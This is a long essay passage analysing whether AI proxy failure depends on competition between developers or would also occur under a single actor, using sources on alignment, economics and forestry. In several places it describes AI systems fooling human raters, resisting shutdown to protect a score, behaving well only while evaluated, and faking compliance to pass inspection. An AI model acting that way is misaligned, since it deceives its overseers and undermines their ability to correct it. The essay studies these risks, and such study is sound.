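Christiano replied that he was assuming AI would make measurable goals easier to pursue, relative to other goals, than they are now. He wasn't assuming any change in the strength of competition. Ngo later added a note to the essay saying that competition didn't seem to be what Christiano had meant.

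But Christiano's reply also relies on competition. He says that people and organizations with easily measured goals outcompete those whose goals are harder to measure, and so come to control more and more resources. If a company that wants profit grows faster than one that wants its customers to live well, society will drift toward profit even if neither company changes its goal. This can happen without competition getting any fiercer, but it can't happen to a single actor, because it has no competitors.

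He also mentions, almost in passing, that organizations come to focus on the parts of their own goals that are easy to measure. This could happen to a single actor, but it isn't enough to produce proxy failure. Suppose AI makes a world government a hundred times better at reducing reported crime but only twice as good at earning its citizens' trust. If the two goals don't conflict, both improve and the government loses nothing.

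Two more conditions must hold for the government to end up worse off. First, reducing reported crime has to start damaging trust, perhaps because the police have run out of honest methods and the next easiest is to frighten people out of reporting crimes. Second, the government has to miss the damage or be unable to stop it. The first condition seems likely if the AI keeps pushing the number down for long enough. The second is harder to judge, and much of the rest of the exchange is relevant to it.

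Ngo distinguished measurements cheap enough to use for training an AI from more expensive ones that can show whether it works well after deployment. For example, the police could train an AI on reported crime, then pay for a careful survey of victims to check the results. Ngo argued that the AI wouldn't have learned to game the survey, since it never trained on it. Christiano expected the gap between the two kinds of measurement to be small, because developers would keep looking for training methods that also did well on the expensive kind. He gave the example of developers who care about how things look after a century, but train an AI on people's judgments after a week and decide whether to keep it based on judgments after a year. The AI could do well on both sets of judgments and still lead to bad results after a century.

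They also disagreed about what goals an AI would learn. Ngo argued that an AI clever enough to hide crime from surveys would also be clever enough to follow a vague instruction like "make the city safer." He thought training on many different tasks would probably teach it to follow instructions in general, without favoring measurable goals. Christiano thought it might be just as likely to learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. This would earn at least as much reward in training, and more whenever the person could be fooled. Ngo replied that for most of its training the AI wouldn't be good at fooling people, so it would have little reason to learn to try.

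Selection by results can also happen without competitors. A world government might try twenty policing systems, keep the three with the best figures and train the next twenty from those. If the most deceptive systems had the best figures, they would spread through the government much as ruthless companies spread through a market. Ngo thought this kind of long-term trial and error was a weak force, because each round takes a year or more and most human progress comes from deliberate design and quick experiments.

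Christiano's argument can hold without competition between organizations, but it is weaker. A company in a market can't stop customers from going to a more ruthless rival. The world government chooses its own policing systems, so if it had reason to distrust the figures, it could choose on other grounds or reject all the systems.

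## The view that the two causes work together

In 2018, before any of these stories appeared, the interviewer in 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions* asked Christiano how much of the danger came from an arms race. He replied that competitive pressure "in some sense, is the only reason there's a problem." If everyone's property were completely secure, he said, people who worried about AI could use their own land and resources to develop the technology as slowly as they liked. In the real world, most resources are still unclaimed, especially in space, and whoever develops technology fastest will get more of them.

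He then partly took this back. He said that even with nobody forcing them to hurry, most people want nicer things next year, and many would use AI as soon as it was practical to get richer. So the problem would remain, but "maybe it would be a third as large."

This is the closest thing in the debate to a numerical answer, but it was an offhand guess. Christiano was talking about AI alignment in general, which covers AI systems that seek power as well as those that pursue bad proxies. Earlier in the interview he gave profits and clicks as examples of what AI might end up optimizing, so he had proxies at least partly in mind. He expects a third of the problem to remain because of impatience, which could vary a lot between single actors.

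Just before giving this figure, Christiano described how the two causes interact. Nobody knows how to build AI that is both as effective as possible and reliably beneficial, so anyone using AI has to trade one off against the other, and competition pushes people toward effectiveness. He said the solution was either an agreement to resist that pressure or a technical advance that removed the trade-off.

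Rohin Shah came to a similar conclusion in his newsletter on alignment research, where he reviewed Critch's production web and Christiano's second story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. Critch presents his story as a failure of coordination and Christiano presents his as a failure of alignment, but Shah thought the stories were much alike. In his view, neither story would seem very plausible if people eliminated either failure or made it much less severe.

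Shulman says competition is the main reason badly aligned systems would get "long enough leashes to bring catastrophe." This suggests that the two failures combine, with the wrong objective making the AI dangerous and competition making its owner stop supervising it. Shulman also expects good alignment to remove most of the risk. These claims are consistent, even though each may seem to put most of the blame on a different cause.

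### Dividing the blame

Suppose the harm is 1 when an AI has the wrong objective and its owner has rivals. If we use Christiano's guess for the harm from a wrong objective without competition, that harm is 1/3. He gave no figure for the harm from competition when the AI has the right objective, so suppose it is 0.1. With neither cause, there is no harm.

Removing competition reduces the harm from 1 to 1/3, preventing 67 percent of it, and correcting the objective reduces it to 0.1, preventing 90 percent. These add up to 157 percent because 57 percent of the harm happens only when both causes are present. Either remedy would prevent that part, so it is counted twice.

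Epidemiologists often find that the shares of a disease attributed to different causes add up to more than 100 percent. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give a made-up example in which the yearly rate of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people is 12 among those who smoke and drink, 4 among those who only smoke, 3 among those who only drink, and 1 among those who do neither. Among people who do both, smoking therefore accounts for 75 percent of the cases and alcohol for 67 percent. Rothman and Greenland note that when many causes interact, the sum of such percentages has no upper limit.

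Introducing the causes one at a time makes the shares add up to 100 percent, but each share then depends on which cause comes first. If the wrong objective comes first, it raises the harm from 0 to 1/3, and competition then adds the other 2/3. If competition comes first, it adds only 0.1, and the wrong objective adds 0.9. Analysts have the same problem when they try to explain why a bank's forecast has changed. As *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains, they can replace the old inputs with new ones step by step, but the order can greatly change how much of the difference each input seems to explain.

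The usual solution is the Shapley value, which averages each cause's contribution over every possible order. It comes from game theory and, according to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), was originally meant to divide money fairly among producers who had earned it together. With two causes there are two orders, so the objective's share is the average of 1/3 and 0.9, or about 62 percent, and competition's is the average of 2/3 and 0.1, or about 38 percent.

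These shares depend heavily on the figure of 0.1, which is only an illustration. The table shows what happens if competition alone does much more harm.

| | Competition alone does 0.1 | Competition alone does 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented by removing competition | 67% | 67% |
| Harm prevented by correcting the objective | 90% | 50% |
| Objective's Shapley share | 62% | 42% |
| Competition's Shapley share | 38% | 58% |

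With only two causes, the one that does more harm by itself always gets the larger share. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a closely related formula. In this example, competition gets the larger share when the harm it does by itself exceeds 1/3. Christiano and Critch disagree, roughly, about how much harm competition does by itself. Christiano's savings example suggests that owners with well-aligned AI would lose very little to their rivals, while Critch thinks they could lose almost everything. In the comments on his post, Critch predicted that if humanity is on track to survive, this will be mostly because of progress on bargaining and governance, and he suggested using the Shapley value to define "mostly because of."

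But the number they disagree about doesn't affect what happens under a single actor. Removing competition prevents 67 percent of the harm in both columns, because the result depends only on how much harm the wrong objective does alone. It can therefore be true both that competition deserves less than half of the blame and that removing it would prevent two thirds of the damage.

The Shapley value isn't the only way to divide the blame either. Luo and colleagues look at workers who smoked, were exposed to asbestos on the job and got lung cancer. When they treat the two causes equally, smoking gets 52 percent of the responsibility and asbestos 46 percent, with the rest going to the worker's background risk. When they apply a rule for people who think a negligent employer is more blameworthy than a smoker, the same medical data give asbestos 56 or 57 percent and smoking 40 or 41.

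Rothman and Greenland doubt that it makes sense to divide an effect among its causes. Some chickens develop yellow legs if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will think the color is genetic, because only one breed turns yellow. A farmer who owns only that breed, but feeds some of the birds white corn, will think it depends on diet. Similarly, two people could reach different conclusions about AI, each correct for the cases they compared. Someone who compared well-aligned and badly aligned AI in the same cutthroat market would conclude that the objective matters, while someone who compared monopolies with struggling companies, all using the same badly aligned AI, would conclude that competition matters.

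A more practical approach is to ask how each cause could be addressed. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that saying a risk factor causes a certain share of deaths means little without a specific way to remove it. For example, if everyone in the United States stopped being obese, the effect on deaths would depend on whether they lost the weight through exercise or liposuction. Competition between AI developers could also end in several ways. A treaty that left every project running at a slower pace would keep the outside critics, while a conquest would remove them, so the two could have very different effects on proxy failure.

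In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano said he thought that how people behave, including whether they can reach agreements, would affect the outcome more than technical research done in advance, but that behavior was much harder to change. In his view, increasing research by 10 percent would be very cheap, while a similar change in how people behave would be an enormous project. The cause responsible for more of the harm can therefore still be the worse one to work on. Shah leaned toward alignment as the better topic for an extra technical researcher, though he thought it mattered more which topic the researcher found interesting.

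### Which kinds of lock-in need rivals?

The arithmetic represents harm as a single amount, but it also matters whether people can undo the harm. In the first part of *What failure looks like*, AI doesn't directly kill everyone, so the damage is permanent only if people lose the ability to correct it, which is called lock-in. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), Sam Clarke suggests five mechanisms that could cause lock-in, some of which depend on competition more than others.

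The first cause is short-term incentives, which keep everyone using AI to pursue proxies for fear of falling behind. Most of this ordinary coordination failure would disappear without rivals, but the problem in Clarke's own example would partly remain. He says American police departments use predictive algorithms that are biased against people of color. A police chief who saw that the focus on reported crime was having perverse results couldn't easily change course, because the department's figures would get worse and the chief's career would suffer. The chief has no rival police force to fear, but is afraid of being judged on the figures. An official in a world government could be judged the same way.

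Shah questioned this example in a comment, imagining somebody with dictatorial power who could choose between a biased algorithm, with less crime and lower costs, and human officers, with more crime, higher costs and their own biases. Shah wasn't sure that this person would choose the officers, even after thinking about the long term. This is close to the single-actor test and shows how hard it can be to establish that a real proxy has failed. Clarke accepted the point but added that using the algorithm now might entrench it, or set a precedent for using more powerful systems in the same way.

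Clarke's second mechanism is regulatory capture, in which the people who profit from something gain influence over those who are supposed to regulate it. Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019, and five oil companies have spent €251 million since 2010 on lobbying the European Union to weaken its climate laws. Regulatory capture can happen without competitors, and a monopolist would have even more profit to protect, but it requires a division between the people who benefit and the people who make the rules. A world government could have such a division if, for example, the ministry that ran the policing AI also persuaded lawmakers to leave it alone. If the people at the top benefited and knew what they were doing, the result would be abuse of power rather than proxy failure.

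The third mechanism is ambiguity about whether anything is wrong. For a while, AI that pursues proxies will probably make people better off, and everything that is easy to measure will be improving. Anyone who thinks the world is getting worse may have only a vague feeling as evidence. This ambiguity can arise without rivals, but rivals make it more damaging, because countries that disagree about whether there is a problem are unlikely to sign a treaty about it. A single actor only has to convince itself, but its figures will look just as good, and it has no neighbor doing things differently to compare itself with.

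The fourth mechanism is dependency. Clarke compares AI to electricity. If researchers discovered that electricity would make the distant future worse, people would probably try to modify the grid and challenge the research, but they wouldn't go back to candles. AI could be even harder to give up, because people would lose the skills to replace it. Once AI did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, people would be tempted to save money by closing medical and law schools.

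A single actor could become dependent in the same way, since it would also want to save money. Competition mainly affects how quickly this happens and whether anyone can afford a backup. For example, a world government could keep some medical schools open for decades just in case, while a hospital company that did so might lose its patients to a cheaper competitor.

The last mechanism is opposition from the AI. It could simply become so good at producing excellent figures and persuading people that nobody realizes anything is wrong. It could also actively resist being switched off. For instance, if it has been raising the public's reported sense of security, that number would probably fall without it, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown.

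How far the AI would go depends on how narrow its task is. Clarke imagines a police AI that only tries to minimize each day's complaints. It wouldn't run a long advertising campaign to convince people that complaining is useless, but it might give better protection to people who don't complain. A more general AI could distract its opponents with other issues or cut funding for research into better objectives. Either kind could act this way even if its owner had no rival. Kosoy commented that competition would affect which kind people build, because AI that can make long-term plans is so useful for gaining money and power that everyone has an incentive to create it. A single actor would also find such AI useful, but it could use the narrow kind instead without losing power to a rival.

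So only the first mechanism depends on rivals, and even that one has a version that doesn't. Shah thought dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect lock-in, and a single actor could face both. Competition seems to matter more for how people get into this situation than for whether they can get out of it. They may hand over control because they fear falling behind, then find they can't take it back even after the competition ends.

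Clarke's account of how the Māori lost control of New Zealand has some of the same features. In 1769 they were the only people there. Each tribe had a good reason to sell land to the British for guns, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in wars with those that had them. Trade also made the Māori richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed a treaty they knew would bring more settlers. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought a series of wars against the Māori.

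The British stand for the AI in this analogy. A single Māori government wouldn't have needed guns to defend one tribe from another. It might also have held out for better terms in 1848, when the British bought over 30 percent of the country for roughly NZ$225,000 in today's money. But it could still have misjudged the settlers while trade was going well, and the settlers would still have fought to keep their land. The analogy is loose, because the Māori didn't create the British and never had the power to switch them off.

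It is also unclear whether removing rivals would help by slowing everything down. Clarke notes that slower change leaves more time to act on warnings, but people may ignore a problem that develops too gradually. The effects of climate change, for example, might have prompted more action if they had appeared faster. He is very uncertain but leans toward thinking faster progress is worse, because institutions are slow even when they try hard.

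### Does lock-in require AI that seeks power?

In a later discussion of Christiano's scenario, a commenter argued that none of the mechanisms on Clarke's list would cause a lasting catastrophe unless the AI was also seeking power. Short-term incentives and ambiguity already exist, and the commenter saw no reason why they should be much worse in a few hundred years. Regulatory capture is mainly a problem of companies with bad values, which better alignment wouldn't solve. Dependency explains why people would keep using AI, but not why they would keep using *misaligned* AI. Banning social media would be very hard, for example, but YouTube was able to change its recommendation algorithm from maximizing clicks to learning from human feedback. The remaining mechanism, opposition, is in its strongest form a way of seeking power. Another participant agreed that this was the main way the problem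 would become permanent.

This is a good objection to the claim that bad proxies would ruin the future by themselves, but it assumes that people can still recognize and fix the problems. Ambiguity and dependency both make this harder. YouTube's change also replaced one measurement with another, and a viewer's feedback isn't the same as their long-term interest. A temporary proxy failure can also do great harm. A world government that spent a century maximizing reported security before noticing that its citizens were miserable would have lost a great deal, even if it then fixed the problem.

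If the objection is right, permanent damage depends less on rivals than the rest of the harm does, because an AI that seeks power has a reason to resist its owner even if the owner has no rivals. An AI with a bad proxy may seek power simply because being switched off would lower its score. But it also needs an opportunity to take power, and if Shulman is right about leashes, competition is the main reason anyone would give it one.

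## The view that a single actor would do worse

Competition may push people to hand control to AI, but it can also reveal their mistakes. A company with a bad product, for example, loses customers to a rival with a better one. If such corrections do more good than the pressure does harm, removing rivals would make proxy failure worse, or at least longer-lasting.

### Knowledge the center can't collect

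In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority could have all the knowledge it needed to run an economy. Much of that knowledge concerns a particular time and place. For example, a shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and a manager knows which machine is standing idle. Hayek thought such knowledge could never reach a planner as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

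Prices let people adjust to scarcity without anyone having to gather all the facts in one place. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, although hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

A proxy is usually a statistic of the kind Hayek distrusted, and a single actor would probably rely heavily on such statistics. A local police officer may know that people on one street have stopped reporting burglaries because they fear the police, while a world government might see only that reported burglaries had fallen.

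But prices also leave things out. Buyers can learn from the price of tin that tin is scarce, but not that the mine is poisoning a river. And Hayek was arguing against central planning, not against a single power at the top. He concluded that planners must leave many decisions to the "man on the spot," and a world government could do that by keeping markets and local councils. It could also have an AI read millions of detailed local reports without first reducing them to statistics, though people might tailor those reports to influence what the AI does.

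### Leaving

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organization's decline by complaining, which he called voice, or by leaving, which he called exit. Exit is a useful check on proxies because people leave for many reasons, including ones nobody measures. For example, a government that has reduced reported crime by terrorizing the population will notice if half its doctors emigrate.

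The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* points out that national governments compete for businesses, investment and productive workers, which gives them some incentive to adopt better policies. A world government would have no such incentive, since nobody could leave. But this competition mainly protects people whom other countries want. If AI does most of the work, few countries may compete for anyone's labor, and the option to leave could put much less pressure on governments, even in a world with two hundred countries.

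The option to leave can also weaken pressure for change from within. Hirschman described how Nigeria's state railway stayed bad despite competition from trucks, because the customers most likely to complain had switched to trucks and the railway could rely on public money. People living under a single actor could not leave, but the most dissatisfied would still be there to press for change, if the actor let them.

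### Forests managed for timber

The political scientist James Scott opens *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with a case in which officials managed a whole landscape for one number. In the late eighteenth century, the governments of Prussia and Saxony saw their forests mainly as a source of revenue. Peasants used leaves as fodder, fruit as food, and bark and roots as medicine, but officials ignored these uses because they brought in no money.

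The forester Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had assistants walk side by side through a sample plot, carrying nails in five colors, one for each size of tree. They tagged every tree and then counted the nails they had left. Mathematicians made tables of how much wood a standard tree of each size contained, and foresters could use these to estimate the yield of an entire forest without looking at it.

They then made the forest more like the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted trees of the same age in straight rows, often all of one species, usually Norway spruce or Scotch pine. The first crop could take eighty years to mature, and it was so profitable that few people tried to bring back mixed forests. But it grew well largely because it drew on soil that the old forest had built up. Later crops did worse. Scott quotes a forestry expert who puts the loss of production at 20 to 30 percent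 over two or three generations of spruce. The dead wood and wildlife that the foresters had removed turned out to have kept the soil fertile, and storms and pests did more damage to trees that were all alike. The foresters put up nesting boxes and had schoolchildren look after artificial ant colonies, but they went on planting a single species.

The peasants' losses were mostly not proxy failure, because the officials had never managed the forests for the peasants' benefit. The fall in timber is closer to proxy failure, since the officials wanted a large and *constant* supply of wood but had optimized the yield of the first crop. Even this is uncertain, because the 20 to 30 percent loss is relative to earlier spruce, and the later crops may still have been worth more than the old forest.

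The introduction to Scott's *Excerpt from Seeing Like a State* says that his cases support Hayek's argument against central planning, although Scott disclaims any affinity with Hayek. Scott's forestry case is weaker evidence that rivals expose errors. Prussia and Saxony had plenty of rivals, and Scott says commercial owners reasoned in virtually the same way as the state. Foresters in France, England and the United States copied the German method while it still seemed to be working. Rivals can expose an error only if one of them does something different and the difference in results becomes visible before everyone else has copied the error.

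### Hanson on world government

In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson worries that a world government would decay with age. Large software systems become so tangled that they are too expensive to change, and their owners eventually discard them. Legal codes grow more complicated, and older companies grow more slowly. An industry can survive this because new companies replace old ones, but a world government would have no replacement. Without outside threats, its politicians would also be freer to fight one another, enrich themselves and suppress dissent. Hanson leaves open whether global governance is more like an aging company or an open industry.

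Decay is different from proxy failure, and a decaying government might be too incompetent to optimize a proxy very hard. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries more about a world government that is good at pursuing the wrong goals. He imagines it using futarchy, a system he invented in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. If its goal were to last as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might prevent any rival from arising while its culture drifted toward extinction. If the residents would have wanted humanity to continue, this would be proxy failure under a single actor.

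Hanson thinks weak government used to limit such drift. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he explains that governments couldn't run most of society, so there was a lot of competition, and cultures that worked badly tended to lose. A more competent government could do without this competition. Places that chose good goals might do far better than before, but those that chose bad ones would go wrong faster.

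However, Hanson counts a culture as working if it is adaptive in the biological sense. Competition favors cultures that survive and spread, whatever their members value. Competition might rescue a dying culture, but on Alexander's island it eliminated the rats who made art.

### A single AI

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar argument to AI. Developers mostly train AI on fixed collections of text and fixed tests, which don't react to what it does. Once the AI is in use, people and institutions change their behavior in response. The harder it exploits a pattern in its data, the more reason they have to break the pattern. If it optimizes a metric, the people it measures adapt, and the metric no longer measures what it did. This can happen even without a rival developer. For example, citizens of a world government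 would also learn which behavior gets them into trouble with its police AI.

Trivedi and colleagues consider the objection that one well-aligned AI would be easier to make safe than several, which could race to the bottom, collude or get stuck. They answer that even a single AI would have to deal with people and institutions that react to it. They add that it would be a single point of failure, because if its alignment were subtly wrong, there would be no second system to fall back on, no competitive pressure and no independent check.

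One of their examples shows how such a check could disappear. Young radiologists learn to read scans that an AI has already annotated. Older radiologists get out of practice and catch fewer of the errors the AI misses. The AI then learns from the doctors' confirmations of its own suggestions. If every hospital used the same AI, eventually no doctor might be able to tell that it was wrong.

This argument relies mostly on analogies to the internet, immune systems and ecosystems, which are resilient because they have many parts. Having many parts helps only if they fail in different ways. Competing companies that train similar systems toward similar goals may all make the same mistake, as the foresters did. Trivedi and colleagues don't trust competition alone to fix things either. They point out that pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating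 with one another.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a formal result about what happens when all copies of an AI behave alike. In its model, an aligned copy spends some of its resources helping people, so it reproduces more slowly. Occasionally a failure hits every copy at once, and people then restore some of them, preferring those that were helpful. When copies act independently, natural selection tends to favor a mixture in which some copies help people as a kind of insurance while the others concentrate on reproducing.

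When all copies must act alike in each generation, they can't split up in this way. Selection then favors either always helping or never helping, except in an exact tie. The table applies Lo and Zhao's formulas to an example in which helping reduces reproduction by 10 percent, a failure occurs in 5 percent of generations, and people always recognize the helpful copies. The first column compares the AI's ability to restore itself with people's ability to restore it.

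| AI's ability to restore itself, relative to people's | Helpful share if copies act independently | Helpful share if copies act alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 36% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 31% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 0% |

Lo and Zhao conclude that coordination makes alignment harder to sustain, because alignment disappears at a lower level of AI independence. In this example, coordination also makes alignment complete while it lasts. A single coordinated AI would therefore be a bigger gamble, though not always a worse one. The result concerns copies of an AI, not states or companies, so it doesn't show that a world government would be all good or all bad. Alignment in the model also means helping people even when the AI loses something by it, which is different from choosing the right thing to measure.

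### Rivalry inside the actor

An actor with no outside rivals still contains departments, officials and AI agents that compete for budgets, promotions and computing power. They compete on whatever their superiors measure, so they have the same reason as Clarke's police chief to protect their figures. Soviet factory managers, for example, had reason to exaggerate their output.

Another part of Lo and Zhao's model shows how this could work with AI agents. People punish AI systems that seem to put their own reproduction first by limiting how many copies run, but they misjudge 10 percent of cases. Honest compliance reduces a system's growth by 10 percent. Faking compliance reduces it by 15 percent, but a faker always passes inspection. The figures below show how fast each kind grows, where 1 is the growth of an unpunished selfish system.

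| Penalty | Selfish | Compliant | Faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 |

A light penalty leaves the selfish systems ahead. A very severe one lets the fakers win, because inspectors sometimes punish honest systems by mistake. Honest systems do best only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. An overseer without rivals could therefore fill its own data centers with fakers by being too strict, but it could avoid this by inspecting more accurately. If inspectors never punished honest systems by mistake, fakers would never beat those systems in this example, however severe the penalty.

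This raises the question of whether a single actor can exist. If "single" means having no internal rivalry, no organization made up of many people qualifies, and even one AI might not. Trivedi and colleagues describe a model as a strategic player in a game against its developers if it behaves well only while they are evaluating it.

But the counterfactual test only requires that no rival can displace the actor, so a government could pass it while its ministries fought over money. Clothing manufacturers can't stop competing on price even if they would all prefer to, but a secure government can change what its ministries compete on by rewarding something else. Harm from the ministries' rivalry therefore comes mainly from the objective the government has set, since the government could change it and doesn't.

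This is true only while the government stays secure. In *A Brief Chat on World Government*, an online discussion of Alexander's gardener, one participant suspected that a United States with no foreign competitors would eventually break up, because each state would have less reason to cooperate and more reason to grab what it could. If ministries or regions could overthrow a world government for changing how it judged them, it would face competitive pressure again and no longer be a single actor.

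### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people to function. If AI replaces people in them, the systems may stop serving people even if each AI does what its users ask. Competition is near the center of the argument, since they say those who resist replacing people will eventually lose out to those who don't, and they don't present it as a case against a single actor. But many of the incentives they list would remain without outside rivals.

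| | Incentives that need outside rivals | Incentives that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Companies that keep close human oversight lose to faster ones | AI is cheap to copy and never tires; people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take |
| Culture | Few | AI offers patient companions and cheap personalized entertainment; people who avoid it miss out socially |
| State | Countries that rely on human soldiers and officials lose power to others | AI officials cost less, and they don't take bribes or build their own power bases, if the state can control them |

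Companies make coffee for people because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. If AI does the work, people lose much of their income and their influence over what the economy produces. A monopolist would also be tempted by cheaper labor, though it could afford to keep human workers and overseers.

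Competition between communities has helped protect culture from very destructive ideas. Ideas used to spread only through people, and communities that held such ideas tended to fail. A single world culture would lose this safeguard even without AI. With AI, a destructive idea could also spread through machines that it does not harm.

The state is the most complicated case. Kulveit and colleagues, like Dafoe, think governments have treated people well partly because they needed them. They include the need for taxpayers, soldiers and officials as well as workers. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Removing foreign rivals would reduce the pressure to automate the army, but it would also remove one of a government's reasons for treating people well.

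Some remedies would make people more dependent on the state. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but it would then have economic power over its citizens and would no longer need their taxes.

Much of this would be abuse of power rather than proxy failure. Suppose a government builds schools only because it needs skilled workers, then closes them when AI takes over the work. The government still gets everything it wants, even though its citizens are worse off.

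A government that did care how its citizens were doing, but used economic output to judge this, could suffer proxy failure even without a rival. While the economy depended on human work, sick or badly educated workers reduced output, so output was a rough guide to how people were living. Once AI does the work, output can keep rising while people's lives get worse, so the government can no longer use it to detect the decline.

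Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder future with economic growth, less crime and efficient public services, in which citizens can no longer influence what the state does. This would be a failure by the state's own standards only if it valued citizens' influence and not just the good results.

### Replies

Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would be rigid, unimaginative and inefficient, like a large human bureaucracy. A superintelligent singleton might enforce a few background rules and otherwise leave people alone, so that they hardly noticed it. A good singleton could also keep a variety of societies within its borders, so that people could move between them and the government could compare their results. This would restore some of the correction that outside rivals provide, but Bostrom accepts that if a singleton went bad, the whole civilization would too.

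Internal variety helps only if the government tolerates regions whose results embarrass it. The government also has to judge regions by something other than the proxy, or it will copy whichever region games the proxy best. A participant in *A Brief Chat on World Government* wanted a coordinating body above smaller states "locked in fierce competition." But if losing that competition could destroy a state, each state would again have to sacrifice unmeasured values to survive. To prevent this, the coordinating body would have to make sure that states could fall behind and still survive.

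The same participant thought that large organizations naturally become dysfunctional and that only competition keeps them working. A commenter replied that the forces keeping the American government in order are almost entirely internal. For example, it doesn't fight corruption in order to beat foreign armies. If the commenter is right, elections could keep correcting a world government, provided voters could see what was going wrong.

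Another commenter argued that a singleton AI could check itself for errors because there would be only one version of it, nothing else would be nearly as powerful, and it would know the dangers of internal competition and eliminate it. This is a reasonable answer to worries about decay and rogue departments, but it doesn't help with a wrong objective. An AI built to minimize reported crime would check that all its parts were minimizing reported crime. The better it was at this, the longer it would keep the wrong objective. Somebody would have to compare reported crime with what people wanted to find the mistake, using information the AI hadn't shaped.

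## What formal models say about one optimizer without rivals

Removing every rival to see what happens is easy in a mathematical model, though impossible in the real world. Many formal models of proxy failure already contain only one person, who wants several things, and one worker or machine that pursues the measurable ones.

### One employer and one worker

The idea predates modern AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer whose worker has several tasks, some of them hard to measure. The worker has limited attention, so a bonus for one task draws attention away from the others. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of lower quality. If it also checks quality, the workers may neglect the machines.

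One of their examples is the dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics thought teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills to teach what was on the tests. In 1989 a South Carolina teacher gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to bonuses. In general, the harder it is to measure one task, the smaller the bonus should be for any other task that competes with it for attention. The employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with large bonuses, and the remaining tasks to another.

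The model has only one employer, so measured tasks can crowd out unmeasured ones without competition between employers. But this employer understands the problem and chooses its best contract, accepting less measured output to protect what it can't measure. People who blame competition expect an actor with slack to do the same. A fixed wage works only if people do a reasonable job without a bonus, and an AI trained purely to raise a score might not.

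### One person and one robot

The best-known model of this kind for AI is in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). It describes the world as a list of attributes, and a person always prefers more of each. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and limited resources keep them from all being high at once. The person can tell a robot about only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world little by little to make a score based on those attributes as high as possible.

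In their example, a company that runs a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but its proxy includes only the first two. The true value is the sum of all four, and limited resources mean that the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. As the system optimizes the proxy, the true value rises, levels off and then falls. The true value eventually falls whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

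Their first theorem is that if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible level. To prove this, suppose one of these attributes were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that counts toward its score. That would raise the score, so the robot wouldn't be in a final state yet.

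This isn't necessarily a disaster, since the lowest level may be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the robot will eventually push the true value below any level the person names. The main condition, called compactness, means roughly that moving the world too far in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad. The other is that at least one of the omitted attributes can fall low enough. If both hold, the result is the same whichever attributes the person puts in the proxy and however the robot optimizes it. If compactness fails, a robot could push at least one proxy to its limit while the true value kept returning to an acceptable level.

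Compactness holds, for example, if the attributes contribute separately to value and cost, and each has such strongly diminishing returns that its benefit per unit of resource shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows. This plausibly describes many things people want.

The model has one person, one robot and no competitor. The damage comes from a shared resource limit, a score that omits some of what the person values, and a robot that keeps optimizing that score.

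### An example with 100 units

Suppose an actor has 100 units of a resource, such as land or workers. It uses *m* units for something measured and *u* units for something unmeasured, and the true value of the result is √*m* + √*u*. Because of the square roots, each extra unit given to either use adds less value than the one before. At the start, *m* is 10, *u* is 40 and the other 50 units are idle.

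The actor tells its AI to raise *m*. The AI uses the idle units first, and when they run out it takes units from *u*.

| | *m* | *u* | Idle | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 40 | 50 | 9.5 |
| Half the idle units used | 35 | 40 | 25 | 12.2 |
| No idle units left | 60 | 40 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Half of *u* taken | 80 | 20 | 0 | 13.4 |
| Most of *u* taken | 90 | 10 | 0 | 12.6 |
| End | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |

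The measured quantity rises throughout, while the true value peaks at 14.07 and then falls. The best division, 50 units each, would give only slightly more, 14.14. The first 20 units that the AI takes from *u* reduce the true value by less than 0.7, but the last 20 reduce it by 3.4. At the end the actor would gladly give back some of *m*, so the proxy has failed even without rivals.

### Criticism of the compactness condition

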